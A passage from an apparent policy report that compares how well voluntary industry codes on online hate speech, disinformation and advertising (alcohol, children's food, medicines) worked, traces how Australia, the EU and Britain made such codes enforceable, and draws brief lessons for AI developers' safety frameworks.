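Bukovská, writing for the free expression organisation ARTICLE 19, criticises the code itself on similar grounds. It leaves companies rather than courts to decide what is illegal, under national laws that differ widely, and it gives users no right to appeal when a company removes a lawful post. Some companies offered their own appeals. In the first three months of 2019, Facebook received 1.1 million appeals over posts it had treated as hate speech and restored 130,000 items, according to the European Commission. These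 figures show that mistakes were common, but they don't give an error rate, because many users never appeal and Facebook judged the appeals itself.

Companies also disputed the testers' judgement. In 2022 Facebook disagreed with 15.5% of the notices it received, Instagram with 16.4% and YouTube with 3%. If Facebook was right every time, about half of the 30.9% of reported posts it left online were not violations. The Commission considered a removal rate of just over 70% satisfactory, because the line between illegal and protected speech is often hard to draw.

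The test also measures what the companies do rather than the outcome. It covers only posts that someone reports, but by early 2019 Facebook's software was finding 65.4% of the hate speech the company removed.

### The revised test of 2025

The European Commission resumed official testing after recognising a revised code under the Digital Services Act in January 2025. Its *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) covers a test that ran from early November to mid-December 2025. The target was again to review at least 50% of notices within 24 hours. All twelve signatories agreed to take part, but testers sent relevant notices to only five: Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube.

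Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026) reports that testers sent 3,356 notices, and that the companies on average reviewed 57.7% of them within 24 hours and removed 60.6% of the content. The European Commission warns that the method has changed too much to compare these figures with the earlier series, so they are not evidence of a further decline in speed.

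A platform's removal rate can depend heavily on whether contested notices are counted. Every tested platform except X classed a significant share of cases as disputed or as errors, and many of the errors apparently arose because testers had used the wrong reporting channel. TikTok received 362 notices, of which 241 counted as valid. A platform that removed 170 posts would have a removal rate of 71% if the base were 241 notices, but 47% if it were 362. Companies have good reason to contest bad notices, but they also benefit whenever a failure to remove a post is left out of the count.

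### Outside testing compared with self-reporting

Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter signed both this code and the disinformation code, so the two records allow a comparison of different methods of checking largely the same companies. Under the disinformation code, reviewers found gaps in most of the companies' answers and could rarely tell whether anything was improving. Under the hate speech code, the Commission could show that Facebook had become slower and that Twitter left up more than half of the posts reported to it.

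Companies also published accounts of their work on hate speech, but these were far less useful. In the European Commission's *Information provided by the IT companies about measures taken*, TikTok said its goal was "to eliminate hate", but testers found that its removal rate fell from 80.1% in 2021 to 60.2% in 2022. The Commission noted in 2019 that companies' regular transparency reports omitted review times. But self-reports can be accurate. The French gaming site Jeuxvideo.com said it reviewed over 90% of notices within a day, and when testers sent it 40 notices later that year, it reviewed all of them within that time.

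Outsiders can test a company only where they can both create a test case and see the response. They can do this with a released AI model, by sending it dangerous requests and recording its answers, but not with an unreleased one. Even a public platform goes untested if testers don't choose it. Microsoft was one of the first signatories, but testers sent it no notices in the 2016, 2021 or 2022 tests, so for those years the public had only Microsoft's own account.

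The tests also depend on a sponsor. Most of the groups told Michalon that taking part required considerable staff time, and from 2018 some relied on EU money to do it. The Commission said the 2023 test was cancelled because the code was being revised, while a member of one group said the Commission had not wanted to put "extra pressure" on companies during the negotiations.

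## Advertising codes: complaints, narrow definitions and weak penalties

The groups that tested the EU's hate speech code searched for illegal posts themselves, but most advertising codes rely on complaints to find violations. Advertising codes are also much older. Britain's drug companies adopted one in 1958 and its advertising industry followed in 1961, so researchers have many years of rulings to study from industries where breaking the rules can be profitable.

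### From complaint to ruling

Suppose a parent sees a beer advertisement on a billboard near a school and thinks it breaks the industry's advertising code. She has to find the body that runs the code and tell it where and when she saw the advertisement. Staff check that the code covers the advertisement and ask the advertiser to respond. A panel, whose members the industry often appoints, then decides. If the panel upholds the complaint, the advertiser has to change or withdraw the advertisement. Some panels also publish their rulings or charge the advertiser a fee.

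Many breaches never reach that stage, because few people know the rules well enough to spot one. In Australia, some rules on food advertising applied only during hours that broadcasters had named as children's viewing time. *Compliance with children's television food advertising regulations in Australia* (Roberts, Pettigrew and colleagues, 2012) reports that the schedule of those hours was not public. ACMA, the media regulator, had to ask each broadcaster's permission before giving the schedule to the researchers.

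People who do complain may wait a long time. For *Effectiveness of advertising complaint mechanisms in South Africa* (Mahomedy, Nzimande and Goldstein, 2026), researchers posed as ordinary members of the public and made eleven complaints about nine advertisements. They judged that none was satisfactorily resolved in substance. That result overstates the problem, since they had deliberately sent some complaints to the wrong body and chosen two advertisements that broke no rule. The study's design does less to explain the delays. A complaint about fast-food advertisements took 59 days, partly because an email went into the panel's junk folder. The City of Johannesburg had not answered complaints about two alcohol billboards after a year.

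A ruling that takes 59 days comes too late to stop a six-week campaign. If the only remedy is withdrawal, the advertiser gives up only an ad it has already finished using. Lexchin (2023), in *Complaints about Violations of Voluntary and Pharmaceutical Industry-Run Medicine Promotion Codes*, found that a Canadian board imposed no penalty in four of 41 cases because the company had already stopped using the material.

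Industries sometimes cite a low number of complaints as evidence that their advertising is acceptable. *Analysis of Alcohol Industry Submissions against Marketing Regulation* (Martino, Miller and colleagues, 2017) quotes the Winemakers' Federation of Australia telling a government review that the small share of advertisements complained about showed "no widely held community concern". But people may also stay silent because they have never heard of the complaints scheme or don't expect it to do anything.

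### Alcohol: two panels and two samples

Australia's alcohol industry has a code scheme, ABAC, that checks advertisements before publication and runs a complaints panel but cannot fine anyone. In 2012 two health groups, the McCusker Centre for Action on Alcohol and Youth and Cancer Council WA, set up a rival panel. According to Martino and colleagues, the rival panel received more than twice as many complaints as the industry's panel in its first year and upheld 68% of them, while the industry's panel upheld 7%.

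The two panels judged different cases, so their records don't show that the industry's panel let most offenders off. People who sought out a panel run by health campaigners may have sent it worse advertisements. The health groups also wrote their own code, which seems to be very strict. *Effectiveness of Regulatory Policies on Online/Digital/Internet-Mediated Alcohol Marketing* (Radoš Krnel, Levičnik and colleagues, 2023) mentions a later study in which 94% of 628 Australian alcohol advertisements broke at least one of the code's provisions. Even a fair panel would uphold most complaints under such a code. A clean comparison would require both panels to judge the same advertisements under the same code.

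The number of complaints is more informative than the share upheld. If a new panel can attract twice as many complaints in a year, the industry scheme's low count was poor evidence that the public was satisfied.

Researchers can also compare a sample of advertisements with the industry's own rules. In a 2017 study reviewed by Radoš Krnel and colleagues, Noel and Babor examined 50 Facebook advertisements from alcohol brands that sponsored the 2015 Super Bowl, posted in the month before and the month after the game. They found that 82% broke at least one industry guideline, and half broke guidelines against linking alcohol with success or health benefits.

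With only 50 advertisements, chance could move that figure by about ten points either way. The sample also covers only a few brands around one sporting event, when they may have advertised more aggressively than usual. Guidelines on matters such as "success" also leave a lot to the judgement of whoever applies them.

By contrast, a Finnish and Swedish study in the same review found that only seven of 1,204 social media posts by alcohol brands, about 0.6%, broke the industry's codes. But more than a fifth of the posts contained something that could be read as breaking Finland's legal restrictions. These studies show that a compliance figure can depend heavily on which rules are applied, so they don't give a general rate of misconduct in alcohol advertising.

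### How a narrow definition produces perfect compliance

Food companies' pledges on advertising to children are the clearest example. In 2010 eight global food and drink companies signed a pledge covering the Gulf states. Ten years later, their trade body reported 100% adherence in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates across television, print and the internet. *Marketing of Food and Beverages to Children in the Eastern Mediterranean Region* (Al-Jawaldeh and Jabbour, 2022) contrasts this result with the pledge's limits. The pledge protected only children under 12, applied only to children's programmes, and did not cover shop displays or sponsorship of children's activities.

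The 100% figure may well be accurate, but a company can fully keep such a pledge while children still see its advertisements during family programmes, in shops and at sports events.

New Zealand's code forbids unhealthy food advertisements that "target" children. According to *Food Advertising to Children in New Zealand* (Sing, Mackay and colleagues, 2020), the complaints board in practice required that both the product and its presentation appeal to children, and that children make up a significant share of the expected audience, which the board set at 25%.

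Suppose a cartoon has 40,000 viewers, half of them children, and a talent show has a million viewers, 20% of them children. A crisps advertisement could break the code during the cartoon but would be allowed during the talent show, because children are a smaller share of the audience. A company that moved the advertisement to the talent show would comply with the code while reaching 200,000 children instead of 20,000.

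Sing and colleagues examined 16 complaints from 2017 to 2019 about unhealthy food advertising. Only one, about an outdoor advertisement featuring Santa Claus, was fully upheld under the children's code. Another case involved a bus shelter poster that showed a schoolboy and promoted teddy bear biscuits for lunchboxes. An appeal decision held that the poster targeted adult shoppers rather than children, although the board found it socially irresponsible under its general code.

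The definition of "unhealthy" matters too. Mahomedy and colleagues describe a South African ruling on chocolate milk sold in Barbie packaging. The milk contained 36.6 grams of sugar, but the panel accepted the advertiser's account of its nutritional value and found that the packaging complied.

### What the food studies found

The broadest evidence comes from a systematic review by Boyland, McGale and colleagues (2022) of 44 observational studies on policies restricting food marketing to children. Most of the studies covered television advertising in rich countries. Their outcome measures varied too much to average, so the reviewers counted how many studies found desirable effects and how many found undesirable ones. Studies of mandatory policies more often found desirable effects, while studies of voluntary measures more often found undesirable ones.

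This doesn't mean that voluntary pledges made advertising worse. Many of the studies compared signatories with companies that had not signed a pledge, and signatories may be larger or sell more children's products to begin with. Three studies of the same American pledge, all led by the same researcher, reached different results. The two that compared advertising before and after the pledge found possible improvements, while the one that compared signatories with other companies found that signatories did worse. Boyland and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence on children's exposure as very low.

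The review also offers some evidence that narrow definitions weaken a policy. Of 25 studies of policies that protected only children aged 12 or under, 7 found that exposure fell or may have fallen, compared with 6 of 8 studies of policies that also protected older children. However, most of the policies with the wider age range were also mandatory, so it is hard to tell which feature made the difference.

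Binding rules can have the same weakness. After Britain restricted television advertising of unhealthy food to children, Ofcom found that children saw 52% fewer such advertisements in and around children's programmes. Another study in the review found no overall change in the number children saw across all commercial channels, because companies had moved their advertisements to adult airtime, when more children were watching. Both results can be right, because Ofcom measured only what the rule covered.

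This probably explains part of a wider disagreement between industry and independent researchers. Al-Jawaldeh and Jabbour, citing a 2013 systematic review by Galbraith-Emami and Lobstein, say that reports funded by the food industry suggest impressive compliance with voluntary pledges, but that scholarly studies often find different results. Industry reports usually measure whether companies kept the pledge, while academic studies are more likely to measure whether children saw less advertising for unhealthy food.

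Some company reports were also wrong by the companies' own standards. Roberts and colleagues checked two months of Australian television advertising from 2010 against the broadcasters' schedules. Ferrero, Coca-Cola and Kraft had reported no promotion to children under 12, yet their advertisements appeared during children's viewing time, eight times for Ferrero and once each for the other two. Simplot, which makes frozen fish fingers, had admitted to "occasions" when an advertisement ran by mistake, and the researchers counted 139 of them.

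The same audit found 619 breaches of the mandatory rules and 332 of the voluntary ones. These totals overstate how many advertisements broke the rules, because a single showing could breach several rules and two campaigns accounted for most of the breaches. But they still show that mandatory rules achieve little if nobody checks compliance.

AI developers face a similar temptation when they decide which risks and models their frameworks cover. A developer could report full compliance with its framework and still cause serious harm of a kind the framework left out.

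### Medicines: who complains

The best records of complaints come from the drug industry. *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion* (Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari, 2015) collects nine years of rulings from the industry's own enforcement bodies in the UK and Sweden. Industry and regulators had praised both countries as models of self-regulation, and in both, the public medicines regulator leaves much of the policing of advertisements to the industry.

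| 2004–2012, unless stated | UK | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 933 | 916 |
| Cases ruled in breach | 597 | 536 |
| Breaches treated as serious | 100 | 101 |
| Complaints from drug companies | 26% | 28% |
| Complaints from health professionals | 40% | 7.4% |
| Complaints from the medicines regulator | 0.8% | 11% |
| Complaints from the scheme's own monitoring | 0.2% | 47% |
| Average yearly charges, 2009–2012 | €765,000 | €447,000 |
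| Charges as a share of drug sales | 0.0051% | 0.014% |

In each country, the industry's own judges found more than one breach a week, most often misleading claims. Nobody knows how many promotions doctors saw, so these figures don't show what share broke the rules. They also leave out breaches that nobody noticed and disputes that companies settled privately.

The two countries differ most in monitoring. Both codes called for it, but only Sweden did much of it. Swedish companies had to send copies of their printed and online advertising to a physician examiner, who checked it against the code. These checks led to 430 cases, including 44% of the serious ones. British companies had to send material only when asked, and the British authority's monitoring led to two cases in nine years. Some of the Swedish breaches might have drawn complaints anyway, but probably not all of them would have.

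Britain did better than Sweden at getting individuals to complain. Doctors and other health professionals made 370 complaints in Britain and 68 in Sweden, while current or former drug company employees made 45 in Britain and none in Sweden. Britain has a much larger population, but Zetterqvist and colleagues suggest that confidentiality may also have helped, because the British scheme normally kept complainants' names secret and the Swedish one did not.

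### Competitors as enforcers

In Canada, enforcement depended mostly on complaints from rival companies. Lexchin counted 47 complaints about drug promotion under two codes between 2012 and 2021, and competitors made 40 of them. Six complaints came under the code of Innovative Medicines Canada, the industry's lobby group, which upheld none. The other 41 went to the Pharmaceutical Advertising Advisory Board, whose members include doctors', pharmacists' and consumer groups as well as industry bodies. Those 41 complaints contained 114 allegations, of which the board upheld 71%.

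That success rate suggests competitors bring serious cases. They know the science, watch each other's marketing closely, and lose sales when a rival exaggerates. Unlike most members of the public, they also have the resources to argue about the details of a clinical trial.

But a company has little reason to complain about a practice that benefits the whole industry, or about a misleading claim that takes no sales from its products. It may also fear that its rival will retaliate. Lexchin concludes that the pattern fits a system meant to keep competition fair rather than to make companies behave more ethically. The British and Swedish rules could discourage complaints further, because companies usually had to try to settle a dispute between themselves first, and a company whose complaint failed had to pay the charge.

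The Canadian board also checks advertising before publication, and received about 6,700 to 10,500 submissions a year. Only 12 of the 41 complaints involved material it had approved in advance, which is encouraging, though a low number of complaints is weak evidence here too. The board said it monitored journals and the internet, but none of the complaints came from that monitoring.

Rival AI developers have the expertise to find faults in each other's released models and a commercial reason to publicise those faults. But like other outsiders, they cannot test unreleased models.

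### What a breach costs

A drug company with €1 billion in yearly sales would have paid about €51,000 a year in charges at the British rate and about €140,000 at the Swedish rate. Zetterqvist and colleagues cite an estimate that drug companies in the US spent 9% of their sales revenue on promotion in 2010. For a company that spent that share, the British charges would have added about €1 to every €1,800 it spent on promotion.

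The charges help fund the scheme and were never meant to punish companies. In Britain they did not cover the scheme's costs. By comparison, the US Justice Department recovered nearly $10.5 billion in whistleblower cases between January 2009 and September 2012, equal to about 0.8% of prescription drug sales. Those cases enforced a law against defrauding the government, so the comparison is inexact, and some critics thought even these sums were too small to deter companies.

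Low charges would matter less if bad publicity deterred companies, and the British authority calls publicity its main sanction. It advertises serious breaches in the professional press and can order audits and public reprimands. The industry association can suspend members, and did so temporarily after three of the serious rulings. Even so, seven companies committed more than ten serious breaches each across the two countries. In Sweden, Bayer kept claiming that its impotence drug Levitra worked rapidly despite three successive rulings against it. The Swedish bodies never used their power to order a company to publish a correction.

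### The UK Advertising Standards Authority

The strongest case for advertising codes is the UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which enforces rules written by an industry committee, the Committees of Advertising Practice (CAP). The ASA still handles complaints but no longer depends on them. According to ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025*, complaints took up 67% of the ASA's regulatory resources in 2012 and proactive work took up 5%. By the end of 2025, complaints took up 38% and proactive work 45%.

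Much of the proactive work uses software that collects online advertisements and flags those that may break a rule for experts to review. The system scanned nearly 60 million advertisements in 2025, and The Media Leader's *ASA's AI monitoring system processed twice as many ads last year* (2026) reports that it led to 68 formal rulings, 23% of the total. Its effect on informal enforcement is larger. ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2024* attributes 94% of the 33,903 advertisements changed or withdrawn that year to proactive work and 6% to complaints.

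Advertisers can also get advice before they publish, and CAP's advice team answered 4,343 individual queries in 2025. Seeking advice is optional for most advertising outside broadcasting, but a trade association vets consumer advertisements for over-the-counter medicines in advance. The ASA also has the backing of public regulators with legal powers, including Ofcom for broadcasting, the Gambling Commission, and the medicines regulator.

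The ASA's recent checks give the following results.

| What the ASA checked | Complied | Unclear or possible breach | Likely or clear breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online alcohol advertisements against all the alcohol rules, early 2025 | 96% | 1% | 1–3% |
| Alcohol advertisements for people who are or look under 25, 2026 | 86.7% | 10.8% | 2.5% |
| Gambling advertisements for people who are or look under 25, 2026 | 96.2% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
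| Influencers' labelling of advertisements, 2025 | 57% | 9% used unclear labels | 34% had no label |

The first check covered nearly 6,000 paid advertisements. SBC News (2026) reports that the two checks on age drew on about 13,000 alcohol and gambling advertisements. According to ASA's *U25s in Alcohol and Gambling Ads Online*, all the clear breaches in gambling came from one advertiser, which promised to check ages in future. The ASA formally investigated one alcohol advertiser and ruled against it.

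Advertisers also seem to obey the ASA's rulings. ASA and CAP's *Mid-year report 2025* (2025) says that 97% of formal investigations in the first half of the year were enforced, up from 92% a year earlier. After rulings against airlines, the ASA monitored 140,000 advertisements in April 2024 and found five that did not comply, according to Gordons' *ASA and CAP have Published their Annual Report* (2025). However, advertisers can obey most rulings without complying with the code in most of their advertisements. The New Zealand Advertising Standards Authority's *ASA 2024 Annual Report* gives 99% compliance with the authority's decisions, but that figure leaves out every advertisement on which it made no decision.

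The ASA reported high compliance in most of its checks, but the advertising industry funds the ASA. In the 2025 alcohol check, experts reviewed only the advertisements that the software had flagged, so any breach the software missed counted as compliance. That check also left out brands' own unpaid posts. The later gambling check included such posts, and they accounted for most of the possible and clear breaches. The figures also don't measure how much alcohol or gambling advertising young people see.

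These findings still suggest that industry codes can sometimes work. A scheme that searches for breaches itself, publishes what it finds and can call on a public regulator appears to keep most alcohol and gambling advertisements within its rules. It has had less success with influencers, although the share who labelled their advertisements properly rose from 35% in 2021 to 57%. Influencers far outnumber drinks and gambling companies, and most don't have a licence that could be taken away.

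## How voluntary codes became enforceable, and how long it took

The ASA is strong partly because public regulators can step in when an advertiser ignores it. Most online content codes started without such backing, and governments added it later in one of two ways. In Australia, a regulator asks the industry to write a code, then either makes that code binding or replaces it with its own rules. In the EU, companies first adopted a voluntary code, and the European Commission later attached it to a law.

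### Australia: industry drafts, the regulator decides

The eSafety Commissioner regulates online safety in Australia. Her office, eSafety, explains that under the Online Safety Act 2021 she must ask industry bodies to draft a code for their part of the industry before she can write rules herself. If she is satisfied that the draft offers "appropriate community safeguards", she can register it. The code then binds companies in that part of the industry, including those that did not help write it. If she is not satisfied, she can write an industry standard instead. Parliament can strike down a standard within a set period, but it does not review registered codes in this way.

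In April 2022 eSafety asked six trade associations to write codes for eight parts of the industry, covering the worst material, such as child sexual abuse and terrorist content. One of the six was DIGI, which also runs Australia's voluntary disinformation code. According to eSafety's *Background to the Phase 1 industry codes*, the associations submitted drafts in November 2022. The Commissioner replied in February 2023 that the drafts were unlikely to pass, and the associations sent revised versions on 31 March.

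She registered five of the eight in June 2023, and they took effect on 16 December. She refused two, one covering websites, apps and file storage and the other covering messaging, email, dating sites and online games. eSafety objected that the first did not require services such as iCloud, Google Drive and OneDrive to detect known child sexual abuse material, and that the second did not require email or some partly encrypted services to do so.

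The Commissioner held over the eighth draft, which covered search engines, because it did not deal with the fake abuse images and extremist propaganda that generative AI could produce. OpenAI had released ChatGPT twelve days after the associations submitted their first drafts, and search companies soon announced plans to build generative AI into their products. The associations sent a new version in August, and she registered it in September. eSafety's *Register of industry codes and industry standards for online safety* shows that it took effect on 12 March 2024, only three months after the other five.

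Replacing the two refused drafts took much longer. The Commissioner consulted on her own standards until December 2023 and registered them in June 2024. eSafety's *New world-first standards set new rules* records that Parliament's time to object ran out on 18 November, and the standards came into force on 22 December 2024. Because their drafts were refused, file storage and messaging services went a year longer without binding rules than social networks did. A company that expects a strict rule can therefore gain time by helping to write a weak draft.

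An industry may also end up with a rule it likes less. Information Age's *X wins lawsuit against Australia's eSafety Commissioner* reports that platforms see the messaging standard as more burdensome in some ways than the social media code, which the industry helped write. X went to court over which of the two applied to it. The Federal Court of Australia declared that the standard does not cover X, because X is a social media service. X had also wanted the court to find the standard invalid, but the court did not.

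### The second round

On 1 July 2024 eSafety asked five associations to draft codes to keep children away from pornography, extreme violence, and material on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. The drafts were due on 19 December. eSafety says the Commissioner granted several extensions at the industry's request, partly so that companies could take account of Australia's new minimum age for social media. Most drafts arrived on 28 February 2025 and the last on 27 March.

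In April the Commissioner told the associations that none of the drafts was good enough and gave them until 20 May to make improvements. After registering three codes on 27 June, she warned that she would write standards if the rest did not pass. eSafety's *Background to the Age-Restricted Codes* says one of her main concerns was AI companion chatbots, because the drafts did not deal with chatbots inside messaging services and social networks. The associations returned final drafts on 4 July, and she registered the other six codes on 9 September.

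The first three codes took effect on 27 December 2025 and the other six on 9 March 2026, according to eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards*. Some duties started later. eSafety's *Frequently asked questions about access to online porn and other adult content* gives search engines until 27 June 2026 to introduce age checks for logged-in users, and app stores until 9 September for people downloading adults-only apps.

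The Commissioner did not have to write any standards this time. Her refusals in 2023 probably helped by making the threat believable. She had also published a list of suggested measures when she asked for the codes, so the associations had a clearer idea of what she would accept.

### What enforcement followed

eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes* lists seven actions between August 2025 and early November 2026. Four concern the standards that the Commissioner wrote, and three concern the second-round codes. None concerns the six first-round codes that industry wrote, although five of those had been in force since December 2023. Industry may have written codes that are easy to satisfy, or the worst offenders may simply run the kinds of service that the standards cover.

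The regulator has become quicker. Its first listed action under the standards, against the video chat service OmeTV, came eight months after they took effect. Its first under the second-round codes came ten weeks after those took effect, against a "nudify" service, which uses AI to turn photographs of real people into sexual images. eSafety (2026) says the Argentina-based provider had ignored its approaches, so it ordered the company to introduce better protections for children within 14 days. If the company refuses, eSafety can seek a penalty of up to A$49.5 million and tell search engines to stop listing the site. Similar pressure in late 2025 led three other nudify services to leave Australia. They have since returned under a new owner, with age checks.

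In June 2026, eSafety's *Notice directing compliance with Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2026) gave another generative AI service until 16 July to comply. In November eSafety acted against a provider that had neither assessed its risks nor explained its risk profile when asked.

The largest case so far is against the messaging service Telegram. eSafety alleges that terrorist videos stayed online for up to three weeks after Australian users reported them, and that Telegram failed to detect well-known footage, such as video of the 2019 Christchurch mosque shooting. It is seeking a penalty, which could reach A$54.6 million. The Australian Government's *Statement eSafety Commissioner's enforcement action against Telegram* calls this the first Federal Court action under the first-round codes and standards. eSafety filed the case in July 2026, more than four years after asking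 industry for the codes, and the court has not yet ruled.

A regulator can obtain enforceable commitments without a court judgment, as eSafety did with the gaming platform Roblox. Roblox had announced safety improvements in 2025 after long discussions with eSafety. Early in 2026, eSafety's staff tested the service and found that adults could still send connection requests to young children without a parent's consent. Roblox maintains that it was meeting its obligations, but in August it signed an undertaking that a court can enforce. According to eSafety, the company had three months to make the changes and must hire an independent auditor to assess whether they work. eSafety had never required such an audit under the Act.

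Parliament has already passed a broader law that gives platforms a general duty to protect users, as the Australian Government announced on 25 November 2026 (*Australia’s Digital Duty of Care becomes law*, 2026). Smalley (2026) reports in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* that platforms will have to write a risk assessment every year. The law allows fines of up to 5% of global revenue and lets users sue (Stan, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*, 2026).

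One reason for the change was an official review's finding, cited in the Office of Impact Analysis's *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026), that the existing system had not kept pace with changes online. The September draft of the new law, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), included a schedule that would repeal the industry codes and standards, so the second-round codes may be short-lived.

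### The EU: a voluntary code gains a law

The EU's disinformation code took longer. The first companies signed it in October 2018, and a stronger version followed in June 2022. The preamble to the 2022 version already stated the aim of making it a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act. The Commission recognised it as one in February 2025, with effect from 1 July 2025.

Signing the code is still voluntary, but signatories now risk more. If the yearly audit finds a problem, the platform has a month to deal with the auditor's recommendations and report back to the Commission. A platform can decline a commitment, but if it doesn't explain why, the Commission may count the refusal against it when deciding whether the platform has met its duty under the Act to reduce risks such as election disinformation.

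The code's commitments became subject to audit six years and nine months after the first companies signed it, and three years after the 2022 version. The first audits belong to the 2025–26 cycle. An audit of the first full year under this requirement could not have finished before July 2026, nearly eight years after the first signatures.

### What companies dropped before the audits

In January 2025, shortly before the Commission recognised the code, it published new lists of the measures that Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok were willing to accept. Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit that has itself signed the code, compared these with the 2022 lists in *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*. It found that the companies had cut their measures by 31%, from an average of about 77 of the 132 measures per service to about 53.

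| Company | Service | Measures in 2022 | Measures in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Microsoft Advertising | 49 | 21 | −57% |
| Microsoft | Bing Search | 75 | 33 | −56% |
| Microsoft | LinkedIn | 99 | 47 | −53% |
| Google | Google Advertising | 69 | 42 | −39% |
| Google | YouTube | 77 | 58 | −25% |
| Google | Google Search | 70 | 55 | −21% |
| TikTok | TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
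| Meta | Instagram | 113 | 96 | −15% |
| Meta | Facebook | 112 | 96 | −14% |
| Meta | WhatsApp | 33 | 30 | −9% |
| Meta | Messenger | 34 | 31 | −9% |

The total understates the change, because companies kept most of the administrative measures, such as filing reports and attending meetings. Excluding those, the average service cut its measures by 44%, from 44.5 to 24.8. By 2025, more than half of the measures a typical service accepted were administrative. The deepest cuts were to measures on fact-checking (64%), political advertising (55%) and support for researchers (52%). All four companies withdrew from Commitment 27, on sharing data with vetted researchers.

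LinkedIn's explanation is the hardest to accept. The company dropped every fact-checking measure, citing its own risk assessment to argue that the measures were disproportionate to its risks. But as Democracy Reporting International points out, in that August 2024 assessment LinkedIn had rated election misinformation "likely" to occur and "critical" in severity, for an overall risk of "high". LinkedIn had also listed work with outside fact-checkers among the ways it reduced the risk.

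LinkedIn gave a more revealing reason for dropping measures on media literacy and safe design, citing "auditing challenges" and arguing that terms such as "critical thinking" were too vague. It had accepted the same terms in 2022, when no auditor was going to test them. The worry is reasonable for a company about to be audited, but Democracy Reporting International replies that the code is easier to audit than the Act's general duties because it requires specific answers and figures under each commitment.

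Google said the fact-checking measures were not "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable" for YouTube and Search, and that it offered users other ways to judge information, which it did not name in the document. Google, Microsoft and TikTok dropped the political advertising measures because they ban such advertisements. TikTok said it would still try to publish figures on how it enforces its ban, which political actors had got around during Romania's elections. It agreed to keep some fact-checking measures, but only if competing services did the same. Meta kept nearly all of its fact-checking measures, but reserved the right to reconsider after its chief executive's announcement about fact-checking in the United States.

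Some of these cuts probably changed little in practice. A measure on labelling political advertisements does nothing on a service that has none, and a company can continue an activity after it stops promising it. But political advertising does not explain the overall result, because the companies cut the rest of their substantive measures by about 41% even when those measures are also excluded. The change of government in Washington does not explain it well either, since Meta, which linked its position most openly to American events, cut the least.

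The timing and LinkedIn's own words suggest that the coming audits were an important cause. Companies promise more when nobody can enforce the promises, and they withdraw some of them when enforcement approaches. Australia's eSafety codes make this harder, because a company cannot opt out of individual measures in a registered code. AI developers can rewrite their frameworks whenever they choose, so they are at least as free to withdraw commitments as the EU's signatories were.

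### When the threat of law receded

Australia's disinformation code stayed voluntary when the bill to give ACMA enforcement powers collapsed in late 2024, largely because of fears that the government would interfere with free speech. UTS considers those fears legitimate but overblown.

Less than a year later, in October 2025, DIGI published the discussion paper on whether to drop misinformation from the code and cover only disinformation. When the code was new, ACMA had called for it to include both. UTS suggests that the platforms agreed then because they expected few consequences, and that the bill's failure gave them a chance to reopen the question.

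The paper gave arguments for and against the change. The argument for it was that judging whether a post is false is difficult and subjective, especially in political disputes. One argument against it was that a platform can rarely tell whether someone meant to deceive, so a code limited to deliberate falsehoods would be hard to apply. The others were that a broad code can adapt to new problems and makes companies explain more of what they do. In its submission to the review, UTS added that platforms would still act on some misinformation, and that common standards should govern how they do so. It also opposed a proposal to reduce the committee that oversees the code to an advisory role.

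The code had not become narrower by mid-2026. ACMA's *Online disinformation and misinformation* still described it as covering both disinformation and misinformation, with eight signatories. In June 2026 DIGI said an updated version due that year would add some duties. MLex's *Big Tech platforms block 'millions of fake accounts' in Australia* (2026) reports that companies would have to explain their algorithms better, label AI-generated content and formally support the integrity of elections.

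The code survived the bill's failure, but the failure changed what companies were willing to discuss. A year later, the argument had moved from how much power to give ACMA to how much the companies could stop doing. There is less evidence that their conduct changed. ACMA found that signatories had acted on fewer pieces of content in 2024, but the bill was still under consideration for most of that year, so its failure cannot have caused most of the fall.

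### Britain: a law that arrived three years late

Delays can continue after a law is passed. The British government announced in July 2020 that it would try to reduce childhood obesity by restricting advertising for less healthy food and drink. Parliament passed the restrictions in the Health and Care Act 2022, and they were due to start on 1 January 2023. Ministers postponed them to January 2024, then to October 2025, saying that industry needed more time to prepare. In May 2025 they postponed them again, this time to write an exemption for advertisements that promote a brand without showing an identifiable product. The restrictions took effect on 5 January 2026.

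Broadcasters may no longer show advertisements for these products between 5.30am and 9pm, and companies may not pay for them online at any time. This closes a gap in Britain's older rule, which covered children's programmes but let companies advertise during family shows. The ASA handles day-to-day enforcement, with Ofcom as the backstop regulator. Under the brand exemption, however, a fast-food chain can still advertise its name and logo during the restricted hours.

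The prospect of the law did have some effect before it came into force. Major advertisers and broadcasters agreed to follow the restrictions from 1 October 2025, the start date the government had just abandoned. By then the final rules were almost settled, so complying early meant giving up three months of the restricted advertising rather than three years.

### How long each route took

The table shows the number of months from the first formal step to the date each set of rules became binding or, in the EU's case, subject to audit.

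| Rules | Counted from | In effect | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, second round, first three codes | Request, July 2024 | December 2025 | 18 |
| Australia, second round, other six codes | Request, July 2024 | March 2026 | 20 |
| Australia, first round, five codes | Request, April 2022 | December 2023 | 20 |
| Australia, first round, search code | Request, April 2022 | March 2024 | 23 |
| Australia, first round, two standards | Request, April 2022 | December 2024 | 32 |
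| UK food advertising restrictions | Announcement, July 2020 | January 2026 | 65 |
| EU disinformation code | First signatures, October 2018 | July 2025 | 81 |

Australia already had a law setting out what eSafety had to do, while the EU had to pass one after companies signed the code. The EU took about 36 months counting from the 2022 version of the code, not much longer than Australia's standards took. The most plausible reason for Australia's speed is that the Commissioner could impose a standard from the beginning, so industry could delay the process but could not stop it by refusing to agree.

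Even so, no route took less than a year and a half. In Australia's first round, the associations spent about seven months writing the drafts and another seven revising them with the Commissioner. Companies then had six months to prepare. Most of the second-round codes also took 20 months, so experience did not shorten the process much.

One advantage of slow drafting was that the rules could still change when the technology did. ChatGPT appeared eight months into Australia's first round, and the Commissioner could send back the search code before it took effect. Her standards, which took a year longer than most of the codes, cover nudify apps and online marketplaces that offer generative AI models.

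## Which features of codes went with real compliance

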